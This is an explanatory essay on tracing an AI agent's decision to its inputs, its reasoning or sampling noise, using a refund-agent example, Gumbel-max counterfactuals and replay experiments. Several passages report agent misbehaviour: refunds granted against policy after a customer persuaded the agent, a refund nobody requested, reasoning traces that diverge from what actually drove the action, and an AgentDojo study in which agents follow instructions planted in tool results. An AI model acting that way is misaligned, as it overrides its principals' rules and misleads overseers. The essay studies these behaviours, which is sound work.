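# Tracing a Language-Model Agent's Decision to Its Observations, Its Reasoning or Sampling Noise

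## How an agent reaches a decision and where chance enters

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model, a neural network that continues text, in a loop. On each pass, the agent reads new input from outside, writes some reasoning and chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or making a payment. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent can act differently when given the same task twice. Explaining a particular action therefore requires accounting for what the agent had read, the reasoning it had written and which words happened to be sampled.

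Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online retailer. A customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid and attaches a receipt showing a purchase 32 days ago. The agent's instructions include the retailer's policy, which allows returns for 30 days. The agent writes a short paragraph saying that the return window closed two days ago, but that a refund is fair because the lid was cracked on arrival and the customer has proof of purchase. It then approves the refund.

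One explanation for the agent's decision is the message and the receipt it read, and another is the paragraph of reasoning it wrote. Chance may also have played a part, since the same receipt could have led to different reasoning and a refusal.

### The loop

The model's context is all the input it has when it produces its next word. At the start, the context contains the retailer's instructions, a description of the tools the agent may use, and the customer's message. An observation is anything that reaches the agent from outside during the task, such as the customer's message, the receipt, or the result of a database lookup.

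*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model outputs either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the program around the model runs it, adds the result to the end of the context and queries the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user. The model receives its earlier reasoning along with the tool results. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so the model can base a late decision on text that differs from what it originally received.

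A refund usually takes several such rounds. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how well language models grade the work of agents, the instructions require the refund agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before it moves any money.

Each round contains a smaller loop, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes step by step. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a random-number routine uses them to draw one token, a step called sampling. The token joins the context, and the network computes new scores. The model generates both its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers) and the tool call that releases the customer's money this way, one token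 at a time.

Hydari and Iqbal explain that, given the same tokens and the same numerical conditions, the network performs the same operations in the same order and produces the same probabilities. Chance enters afterwards, when a token is drawn from those probabilities. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) describes this draw as a step external to the model.

### Drawing one token

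Suppose the agent's reasoning has reached "The return window closed two days ago," and only three tokens are in the running. The network gives "so" a score of 2, "but" a score of 1 and "and" a score of 0. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z is the score and T is a setting called temperature. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the scores, and dividing by a large T shrinks them.

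| Temperature | "so" | "but" | "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The routine chooses a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.665 gives "so", one from there up to 0.910 gives "but", and anything higher gives "and". If the number is 0.70, the agent writes "but", and the paragraph turns to the cracked lid. At temperature 0.5, the same number would have given "so". As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. When the temperature is set to exactly zero, the software picks the top token every time, though some variation between runs remains.

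Top-p, a second common setting, cuts off the unlikely end of the list. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) defines it, then discards the others and rescales. With p at 0.9 and temperature 1, "so" and "but" together reach 0.910, so "and" is dropped and the other two probabilities rise to 0.731 and 0.269. A random draw of 0.70 now gives "so" again. At temperature 2, the probabilities are so close together that it takes all three tokens to reach 0.9. The token that a given draw selects therefore depends on the settings. It also depends on the receipt, because a receipt from last week would have changed the scores.

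People who use the newest commercial models often cannot change these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. One GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1, according to an error message that a developer quotes in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*.

The draw of 0.70 is random only in a limited sense, since an ordinary algorithm produces it and would produce it again from the same internal state. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man, Jones, who wears a suit if and only if his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to the neighbours, but they are predictable given the coin toss. An agent's draw is random in the same sense, because it has nothing to do with the kettle or the policy and could not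 be predicted from those alone.

### How an early draw reaches the action

Once "but" is in the context, every later probability the network computes depends on it. The word makes a reason for an exception more likely, which in turn makes a refund more likely, and the agent issues the refund through a tool call. The word doesn't guarantee this outcome, and after "so" the agent could still have written that the ordinary return rule no longer applied and that a damage claim did. But the choice of word changes the probabilities at every later step, and there may be several hundred later steps, each with its own random draw.

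In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents that fix bugs in real software, where a run is one complete sequence of observations, reasoning and actions. Two runs on the same task typically first differed within the first 1 percent of their length. For one agent at temperature 1, the median first difference was at the fifth token.

In one pair of runs, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to search for the "Paginator class" and the other with a plan to check the source code in general. The first run then searched a single file, inserted its repair in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Both runs were at temperature zero, so the split came from the variation that remains at that setting and not from random sampling, although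 a randomly sampled word enters the context in the same way. This is only one pair, and later steps could also vary, so the failure may be due more to a later difference than to the one at the 94th token. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes a system that uses agents to evolve programs, also reports that a small early difference, such as which file the agent reads first, carries over into every later turn and can lead two otherwise identical runs to different solutions.

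Most draws, though, involve very little chance. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in a choice, is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that a model wrote while solving competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01, which is near-certainty, for about half of the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. (The choice between "so", "but" and "and" at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.83.) *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens, with the most predictable 60 percent adding almost nothing to the total entropy.

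Wang and colleagues call the open choices in their data forking tokens. These were often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) used the term earlier and found single tokens, some of them punctuation marks, at which a fresh draw led to a very different outcome. When Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at the forking tokens, mathematics scores fell more than when they lowered it only at all the other tokens, which suggests that forking tokens influence the course of the reasoning.

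An uncertain choice of word doesn't always affect the argument. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10 percent of the high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution, and many of the others varied only the phrasing. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) explains that a single probability distribution mixes the choice of wording with the choice of content, so a connecting word can be very uncertain while what follows it is nearly certain. The kettle agent might have reached the refund whether it wrote "but" or "and". We therefore can't tell from the entropy at one word whether the choice affects the argument or only the phrasing.

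Randomly sampling an agent's tokens does not guarantee that its actions will be random. Gu and colleagues asked three of Google's Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. If the models had inspected the servers evenly, an attacker who had studied the pattern would have succeeded 75 percent of the time. Against the models' actual choices, the attacker would have succeeded 96.6 percent of the time for one model and 99.9 percent for the other two, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers. Every token in those answers was randomly sampled, so random sampling alone is a poor reason to attribute an agent's decision to chance.

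### Three answers that overlap

The case for tracing a decision to the agent's observations is strongest when one fact would have reversed it. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests this with a customer who has complained four times about receiving the wrong item, which gives the agent grounds to suspect fraud. An internal note traces every error to one warehouse worker, so an agent that opens it has good grounds to pay. Observations can also lead an agent to the wrong decision. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issues a refund to someone who had only asked about a late parcel, and traces the refund to a stored memory of high ratings after earlier refunds.

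The stated reasoning is the most natural place to look, since it is in plain language and comes just before the action. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, frame the question as why the agent took this action now, given its alternatives, and warn that reasoning traces are self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour. The words "cracked lid" may have led the kettle agent to choose a refund as soon as they entered its context, whatever it wrote afterwards. The reasoning text is also not always visible. In Claude Opus 5.5 the reasoning step is always on, but responses leave out the reasoning text by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

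As for the draw, Hydari and Iqbal's notation shows why it resists being split off from the rest. They write the model's output as

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Here S is the agent's state, including everything it has observed; P is the set of probabilities the network computes from that state; R is the state of the random-number generator; and D is the procedure that draws the tokens. The output Y depends on both S and R. The chain of thought is the first part of Y, and it then joins the context that produces the action. So the receipt and the early draws affect the reasoning, which in turn affects the refund. If the random draw of 0.70 produced "but", and "but" led to the argument about the cracked lid, then both luck and reasoning caused the refund, and the receipt set the probabilities throughout.

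Gu and colleagues point out that by the end of a long reasoning text, a model may already be committed to a choice. The probabilities just before the answer then reflect that text and no longer show how open the choice was at the start. Chance could have affected the kettle agent's decision forty words before the refund, yet an observer who checked one token before it might find the agent nearly certain and wrongly conclude that chance played no part.

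The remedy for a bad decision depends on its cause. If a faulty scan of the receipt caused the refund, the retailer should repair the scanner. If the agent misapplied the policy in its reasoning, the retailer should revise the instructions. If an unlikely draw decided the outcome, better wording may change little, and checking each payment before it goes out is safer. Legal responsibility depends only partly on the cause. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, which the Hitachi Research Institute cites as a standard example, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misleading advice. A wronged customer may not need to know which part of the system failed, but the retailer, the scanner's supplier and the model's developer will want to know before they divide the costs. The cause also affects whether the error will recur. Digital Today relays an IBM executive's account of a customer-service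 agent that approved refunds against policy. Amla (2026), in *Preventing agentic AI drift*, tells what appears to be the same story and adds a cause: one customer persuaded the agent to give a refund and left a glowing review, after which the agent granted refunds more freely. An executive's anecdote is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, a manager who blamed the first refund on chance would have been wrong about all the later ones.

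## What it means to find the reason for one decision

Whether a receipt makes this agent more likely to approve a refund is a different question from whether the receipt caused it to approve the kettle refund. Similarly, smoking raises the rate of lung cancer, but some smokers with the disease would have developed it anyway, and a doctor can't identify them from the rate alone.

An observer can answer the general question by experiment. The agent's propensity to approve is the probability that it approves from a given context. The observer can estimate this by running the agent a few hundred times from that context and counting the approvals, then repeat the runs with the receipt deleted to see how much the receipt changes the propensity. The single-case question is harder because it asks about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in this same run had one thing been different.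 That run is over, and any new run without the receipt uses new random draws.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) places the two questions on different rungs of Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. From lowest to highest, the rungs are correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. Two mechanisms can produce the same distribution of results under every possible intervention but imply different counterfactuals. Repeated runs are interventions, so they can only narrow the answer about one decision to a range. A more exact answer requires an added assumption.

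### How much of the variation a receipt accounts for

Even the general question has more than one answer. Suppose the agent approves with probability 0.9 when it has a receipt and 0.3 when it doesn't, and that half of all cases include a receipt. The overall approval rate is then 0.6. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of the outcome (its average squared distance from the mean) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

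The law of total variance splits that figure in two. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, who study agents that come across planted instructions, write it for a yes-or-no outcome as

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))]

Here s is the situation the agent is in, p(s) is its propensity in that situation, ȳ is the overall rate and E is an average over situations. The first term on the right is the variance between situations. Both propensities, 0.9 and 0.3, lie 0.3 from the mean of 0.6, so this term is 0.3² = 0.09. The second term is the variance within situations. It is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for cases with a receipt and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for cases without one, which averages to 0.15.

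The receipt therefore shifts the probability of approval by 60 points but accounts for only 37.5 percent of the variance. The shift measures how much the receipt changes the agent's propensity to approve, while the share of variance measures how well someone who knew only about the receipt could predict the outcomes. Prediction stays poor because outcomes still vary considerably at a propensity of 0.3. The receipt would account for all of the variance only if it moved the agent from never approving to always approving.

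The share also depends on which cases go into the calculation, while the shift of 60 points does not:

| Cases with a receipt | Approval rate | Total variance | Variance between situations | Receipt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.230 | 0.032 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.090 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.134 | 0.032 | 24% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0 | 0% |

The agent is the same in every row. A retailer that only considers claims with receipts would find that receipts explain none of the variation in its refunds, but this would not show whether the agent relies on them. Measured shares also vary with the set of tasks, and Jia and colleagues found shares from 0.35 to 0.66 for one agent.

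The remaining 62.5 percent can also include more than noise. If s records only whether there was a receipt, the variance within situations includes every other difference between the cases, such as how politely the customer wrote or whether the lid was cracked. Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by defining s as the agent's entire context, reproduced exactly, so that all variance within a situation comes from what the agent samples afterwards. But those samples include its chain of thought, so a decision the agent reached by reasoning and a decision that depended on one stray word both count as variance within the situation.

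### Bounds on a single decision

Suppose repeated runs show a weaker effect, with the agent approving with probability 0.6 when it has the receipt and 0.4 when it doesn't. In the run we want to explain, it had the receipt and approved. What is the chance that it would have refused without the receipt?

Imagine that each run's luck is settled in advance, so that there is a fact about what the run would do with the receipt and another about what it would do without. Every possible run then belongs to one of four groups:

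| Group | With the receipt | Without the receipt |
|---|---|---|
| a | approves | approves |
| b | approves | refuses |
| c | refuses | approves |
| d | refuses | refuses |

The letters also stand for the groups' shares of all runs. Rerunning the agent with the receipt shows that a + b = 0.6, and rerunning it without shows that a + c = 0.4. The four shares add up to 1. This gives three equations for four unknowns, and more reruns can't provide a fourth equation, because no run takes place both with and without the receipt.

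The run at issue approved with the receipt, so it belongs to a or b, and the receipt was necessary only if the run belongs to b. The chance of that is b / (a + b), or b / 0.6. Since a + c = 0.4, a is at most 0.4, so b is at least 0.2 and the chance is at least 1/3. The chance can be as high as 1, because the 60 percent of runs that approve with the receipt and the 40 percent that approve without it need not overlap. If they don't, a is 0 and b is 0.6.

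These two extremes describe very different agents, but counting approvals can't distinguish them. In the first, the receipt turns a refusal into an approval in 20 percent of runs and never does the reverse. In the second, the receipt reverses the decision in every run, from refusal to approval in 60 percent of runs and from approval to refusal in the other 40 percent.

The quantity between 1/3 and 1 is called the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an event would not have occurred without some other event, given that both did in fact occur. If p₁ is the probability of approval with the receipt and p₀ the probability without, their bounds are

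max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The bounds hold when nothing influences both the presence of the receipt and the approval, which an observer can ensure by inserting and deleting the receipt at will. Tian and Pearl also proved that nobody can tighten the bounds without assuming more. For the stronger effect in the previous example, with 0.9 and 0.3, the range is narrow, from 0.67 to 0.78. An observer can therefore learn a good deal about one decision from repeated runs when the effect is large, but very little when it is modest.

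According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible for a disease when exposure more than doubled its rate. The reason is that the lower bound, 1 − p₀/p₁, exceeds one half exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀. The rule is cautious because the true probability may be much higher than the lower bound. In the example with 0.6 and 0.4, the receipt raises the approval rate by a factor of only 1.5, so it would fail the test even though every approval given with the receipt might have depended on it.

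Knowing more about the case can narrow the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived tighter bounds from measurements of other characteristics. Suppose half of the retailer's customers are long-standing ones, for whom the agent approves with probability 1 if there is a receipt and 0.8 if not, while for new customers the probabilities are 0.2 and 0. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, but applying the formula to each group now gives exact answers. The probability of necessity is 0.2 for an approval to a long-standing customer and 1 for an approval to a new one, so it helps to know which type of customer made the request before attributing an approval to the receipt. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly narrows the range using partial knowledge of which variables influence which.

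With a language model, the observer soon runs out of things to measure. Once they have fixed the entire context, only the random draws remain.

The other way to get an exact figure is to assume that the receipt never turns an approval into a refusal. This assumption, called monotonicity, sets c to 0, and Tian and Pearl show that the probability of necessity then equals the lower bound, here 1/3. Epidemiologists make the same assumption when they suppose that a poison never protects anyone. It is doubtful in the kettle case, because the receipt proves the purchase, which favours a refund, but also shows that the customer missed the deadline. In some runs the agent may refuse a refund because of the date on the receipt, when it would have approved the refund without the receipt.

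### Holding the luck fixed

Another approach tries to change the input to software while keeping the randomness the same, which nobody can do with patients. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced the method in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to examine automated treatment policies for sepsis. They wanted to know which of the patients who had died would have lived under a different policy.

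The method needs to sample in a way that separates the randomness from the probabilities. For each option, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a noise value, −log(−log u), which follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds this noise to the logarithm of the option's probability, then picks the option with the highest total. This procedure, called Gumbel-max, picks each option with exactly its assigned probability.

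To get a counterfactual, the observer keeps the noise values from the original run, replaces the old probabilities with the ones the model computes from the changed input, and picks the highest total again. Suppose, as a simplification, that the agent's whole decision is one draw between "approve" and "refuse". With the receipt, the logarithms of the probabilities are −0.51 for "approve" and −0.92 for "refuse", and without it they change places. Here are two runs, both of which approved:

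| | Noise (approve, refuse) | Totals with the receipt | Totals without the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1.03, 0.37 | 0.52, −0.55: approves | 0.11, −0.14: approves |
| Second run | 1.03, 0.84 | 0.52, −0.07: approves | 0.11, 0.33: refuses |

In the first run the noise favoured approval so strongly that the receipt made no difference, but in the second the receipt was necessary for approval. Whether the receipt is necessary depends on the noise for "approve" minus the noise for "refuse". With the receipt, the agent approves whenever this difference is above −0.41, which happens in 60 percent of runs. Without it, the difference has to be above 0.41, which happens in 40 percent. The receipt is necessary in the runs where the difference falls between the two thresholds. These make up 20 percent of all runs and a third of those in which the agent approved with the receipt, so the method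 gives 1/3, the lower bound.

Oberst and Sontag built the Gumbel-max method to satisfy counterfactual stability, under which the outcome can change to another option only if that option's probability has grown by a larger factor than the probability of the original outcome. They prove that with two options this rule implies monotonicity. Gumbel-max therefore assigns no runs to group c, not even those in which the agent might have refused because of the date.

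Ravfogel's group and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separately applied the method to language models, where it is used on every token in turn. Chatzi and colleagues modify the sampler in advance to save the state of the random-number generator at each step, so they can reproduce the noise exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and, for each token, draw noise values from those that would have led the sampler to choose it. This works on texts whose noise nobody saved, but many sets of noise values fit the same text, so it produces a range of counterfactuals. Either way, the observer needs the model's probabilities or control over its sampler, and the providers of the most popular commercial models don't offer that control.

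Chatzi and colleagues had a small model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but then the plots diverged, with Lyra ending up alone and full of regret and Maeve reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 altered answers to ordinary questions, reusing the noise also kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

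The name may not have decided the ending, because the method ties the noise to positions in the text. Once the new version is a word longer or shorter than the old one, the noise that helped to choose "treasure" applies to some other word, so the two versions no longer share the same noise in any useful sense. This misalignment can occur at many points when an agent writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it acts.

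A further difficulty with agents is that holding the sampling noise fixed can preserve the chosen token but change the action it stands for. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion and the noise is held fixed, option 2 again becomes more likely, but it now means standing and facing the animal. The paper instead labels each action by its meaning, here cautious or courageous, and carries over the evidence about the label rather than the token. In a game about social decisions and in two writing tasks, the resulting counterfactuals were more consistent in meaning with the original behaviour than token-level ones were. The method also works without access to the model's internals. However, someone has to choose the labels, and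 an observer who sorts refunds into "generous" and "strict" may get a different counterfactual from one who sorts them into "within policy" and "against policy".

### Why no data can settle the choice of sampler

The figure of 1/3 depends on the Gumbel-max procedure, and other procedures produce approvals at exactly the same rates. One is the single-number draw that chose between "so", "but" and "and", applied here to "approve" and "refuse". If "approve" always comes first, the agent approves when the number is below 0.6 with the receipt and below 0.4 without it. The receipt was necessary when the number fell between 0.4 and 0.6, which is again a third of the approving runs.

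Now suppose the software puts the likelier option first. With the receipt, "approve" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.6, and without it, "refuse" does. Every number that produces an approval with the receipt produces a refusal without it, so the probability of necessity is 1. This arbitrary choice of sorting order moves the probability from one end of its range to the other without changing the approval rates.

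In Oberst and Sontag's example with four outcomes, swapping two entries in the list changes the counterfactual outcome. One of the two orderings replaces the observed outcome, whose probability stayed at 0.25, with another whose probability fell from 0.30 to 0.25. This seems wrong, because a change that leaves the observed outcome as likely as before and makes an alternative less likely gives no reason for the alternative to have happened instead. Oberst and Sontag use the example to argue for their rule, counterfactual stability, which excludes such results. This intuition is the main defence of the rule.

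Ravfogel and colleagues add a defence from the study of human choice. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people choose the option with the highest total when each option's fixed value is added to some independent noise. If a language model chooses among more than two tokens in this way, and its probabilities follow the usual softmax formula, then a theorem shows that the noise must be Gumbel noise. The theorem applies only if Thurstone's model is assumed, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they justify this assumption mostly by precedent.

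Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal argue that stability suits some applications better than others, and that choosing it requires support from domain knowledge. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge this argument and also note that their guarantee of stability does not hold under common sampling settings such as top-p.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects holding the sampler's randomness fixed. In principle, one could trace the actual random numbers and compute what they would have produced from a different input. But if the sampler takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what if there had been no receipt?" would differ from the answer to "what if there had been no receipt and it had been Wednesday?", a difference that is irrelevant to anyone asking about the receipt. Gumbel-max avoids this problem by substituting a different sampler, but in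 Beckers's view this adds a bias towards what actually happened. That bias is unhelpful for explaining a decision, which requires finding changes that would have made a difference.

He proposes treating the draw as pure chance. The counterfactual is then a fresh run on the changed input, and anyone with access to the model can produce one. In the example, the agent would have refused with probability 0.6.

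| How the run without the receipt gets its luck | Chance that it refuses |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise held fixed | 1/3 |
| One number held fixed, "approve" listed first | 1/3 |
| One number held fixed, likelier option listed first | 1 |
| Fresh draw | 0.6 |

Fresh draws are the simplest choice, but they make it awkward to assign causes. Suppose the receipt's file name gains a hyphen and the agent's propensity to approve stays at 0.6. Under the fresh-draw rule, the agent would have refused with probability 0.4 had the hyphen been there. Under Gumbel-max, it would certainly still have approved. Most people would side with Gumbel-max here, since the hyphen had no effect. Beckers gives an example that counts against Gumbel-max, in which a thousand outcomes are equally likely both before and after a change. Stability requires that the same outcome would have come up again, which is a strong claim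 about a random draw made under different circumstances.

An observer who prefers fresh draws can deal with the hyphen by comparing two fresh runs. A new run refuses with probability 0.4 with the receipt and 0.6 without it, so the receipt lowers the agent's propensity to refuse by 20 percentage points. This comparison measures only that propensity. As Beckers points out, counterfactual probabilities for a language model take the same form as ordinary ones on this reading. The single-case question then has no answer beyond the answer to the general question for this exact context. This position is reasonable, and experiments can check all of its claims. Anyone who holds that there is a further fact about this approval has to define what it means to keep the sampling randomness the same, and approval rates can't show whether that definition is a good one.

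### Two sufficient reasons

So far the receipt has been the only reason to approve. Suppose instead that the agent approves with probability 0.9 if it has the receipt, a photograph of the cracked lid, or both, and with probability 0.1 if it has neither. It receives both and approves.

Deleting the receipt leaves the probability of approval at 0.9, because the photograph is still there. The formula puts the probability of necessity between 0 and 1/9 for the receipt, and the same for the photograph. Deleting both lowers the probability of approval to 0.1, which puts the pair's probability of necessity between 8/9 and 1. The approval is overdetermined, meaning that neither item was needed because the other would have been enough. An observer who removes one item at a time would find that nothing in the context mattered much, and might attribute the approval to chance, even though either item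 alone gave it a probability of 0.9.

Tian and Pearl's second measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the chance that a case that lacked the receipt and ended in refusal would have ended in approval with it. If the agent starts with neither item, that chance is between 8/9 and 1, so the receipt is almost always sufficient for approval even though it is almost never necessary.

Under the traditional legal test, the receipt is not a cause of the refund, because the refund would have gone through without it. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a patient must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's lapse. But the refund would also have gone through without the photograph, so the test leaves it with no cause at all, which is hard to accept. One repair is to remove the photograph first and then test the receipt. This shows what effect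 the receipt can have, but not whether it had that effect on this occasion, because the agent may have decided from the photograph alone. To tell those cases apart, an observer needs evidence about the steps between the input and the action.

Sampling noise can be one of the two sufficient reasons. In the first of the two Gumbel-max runs above, the agent approved with the receipt and would have approved without it. With the receipt, approval was the more likely option, and the agent would have chosen it without any noise. Without the receipt, refusal was more likely, but the noise was large enough to change the outcome to approval. Since either the receipt or the noise was enough, it would be odd to credit the approval wholly to one of them. By the Gumbel-max account, two thirds of the approvals in the example are of this kind.

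### Whether noise explains anything

When nothing in the context seems to account for an action, people attribute it to noise. Whether that explains the action depends partly on what randomness is. Pearl, whom Beckers quotes, holds that randomness appears "owing merely to our ignorance" of the underlying conditions. On this view, noise is an ordinary cause that nobody recorded, and attributing an action to noise only says that its cause is missing from the records. A language model's draws, like Jones's coin toss, literally have unrecorded causes of this kind. If the draw is instead pure chance, as in Beckers's models, there is nothing further to find.

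Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether chance events can be explained. Carl Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), held that a statistical explanation must make the event highly probable. By that standard, if an agent has a propensity of 0.9 to approve in a given context, an approval can be explained but a refusal can't. Michael Scriven had described a case in 1959 that doesn't fit this standard. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of them. The syphilis explains the paresis even though it didn't make the paresis likely. David Lewis took a middle position in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He argued that describing a chance event's causes explains why it happened, but not why it happened rather than an alternative that the same causes could have produced.

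Lewis's distinction fits the kettle agent well. The message, the receipt and the policy explain why a refund was possible. If the agent's propensity to approve was 0.6, they don't explain why it approved this time rather than refusing, as it would four times in ten. The draw does make that difference, and it is a cause by the ordinary counterfactual test, since other draws from the same context would have led to a refusal. The objection is that this cause is uninformative, because a draw of 0.70 would explain any other outcome equally well.

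The objection is fair if "noise" is left undefined, but the claim can be made specific. Saying that an approval was largely noise can mean that the agent approves about six times in ten when rerun from this exact context. Reruns could show that this is false. If the agent approved every time, the observer would have to look for a reason in the context. The claim also matters in practice because, if it is true, the same customer could get a different answer by asking again.

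A rare decision can still depend on what the agent observed, so rarity alone is not evidence of noise. Suppose an agent issues a refund in 2 percent of the runs where a certain error message appears in its context, and never otherwise. Both bounds on the probability of necessity are then 1. Each refund depended on the error message, even though the agent issued no refund in 98 percent of the runs where it read the message. Scriven's patients are another example. One of the decisions in the 2026 security incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models was also rare but depended on evidence the agent had seen.

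## Running the agent again from the same point

To estimate how likely the kettle agent was to approve the refund, an observer has to return it to the moment just before it decided, with the same customer message, receipt, order record and everything the agent had written so far. The observer then runs the agent from that point many times with fresh random draws. This procedure is called exact replay. Rerunning the whole task would be a different experiment, because the early steps would vary too and some runs might never reach the same decision.

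Restoring the context is easy if someone saved the text. It's harder to restore the environment, meaning the files, databases and accounts that the agent's tools act on. If the original run had already marked the order as "under review", the database must have that status again, or the next lookup will return something the agent never saw in the original run.

One method is to reset the environment and repeat the recorded tool calls in order, without calling the model. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), which trains agents by returning them to earlier points in their runs, notes that this works only if each action has the same effect every time and everything outside the agent can be reset. Another method is to save copies of the environment during the run. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for programming agents, saves the file system and the matching context after every turn. It also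 forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when the turn ends and the saved files are a complete record. Neither method works on a live payment system, so the retailer would need a simulated copy.

A replay can also go wrong unnoticed, so *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares each replayed step with the record and discards the run at the first mismatch. It then restarts the agent from several steps of a failed run, estimating the chance of success from each, to find where that chance dropped. If the estimates at two neighbouring points differ by at least 0.25, it tests the step halfway between them, and repeats this until it has narrowed the drop to two consecutive steps. Examining one run takes 331 continuations on average.

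### How much is settled by reading

In October 2026 Jia and colleagues used exact replay to measure when an agent makes a decision in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack messaging, office and travel-booking tasks. While working for a user, the agent reads a tool result in which a third party has planted an instruction, and must decide whether to follow it. The researchers replayed each recorded episode up to the first step where the planted text was in the agent's context, and checked that the rebuilt context matched the logged one byte for byte. They checked all the office and travel starting points and found one mismatch, caused by a tool that returned the current time.

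Their main agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They ran it from 518 starting points, eight times each without reasoning and four times with it, and let every run continue to the end of the task. They then used the formula from the previous section to calculate what share of the variance in outcomes lay between starting points. The share is 1 if each starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if the probability of each outcome is the same at all of them.

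Using few runs per starting point inflates this share. If the propensity were 0.5 at every starting point, the true share would be 0, but the observed rates from four runs at each point would vary enough by chance to give an estimated share of 0.25. Jia and colleagues correct for this.

Without reasoning, the share was 0.91, so the agent's decision was nearly settled once it had read the planted text. With reasoning, the share fell to 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 0.22 to 0.38). At 28 percent of starting points, some runs followed the instruction and others didn't, up from 7 percent without reasoning. The share fell by a similar amount, from 0.89 to 0.57, under AgentDojo's own stricter measure, which counts only cases in which the agent carried out the instruction in full.

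| Tasks | Share fixed by reading, without reasoning | With reasoning | Chance that two runs agree, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Slack | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Office | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Travel | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The combined figure of 0.62 is higher than three of the four figures for separate task sets. Combining the sets adds the differences between them to the variance between starting points. For example, the reasoning agent followed the instruction 6 percent of the time in office tasks and 67 percent of the time in Slack tasks.

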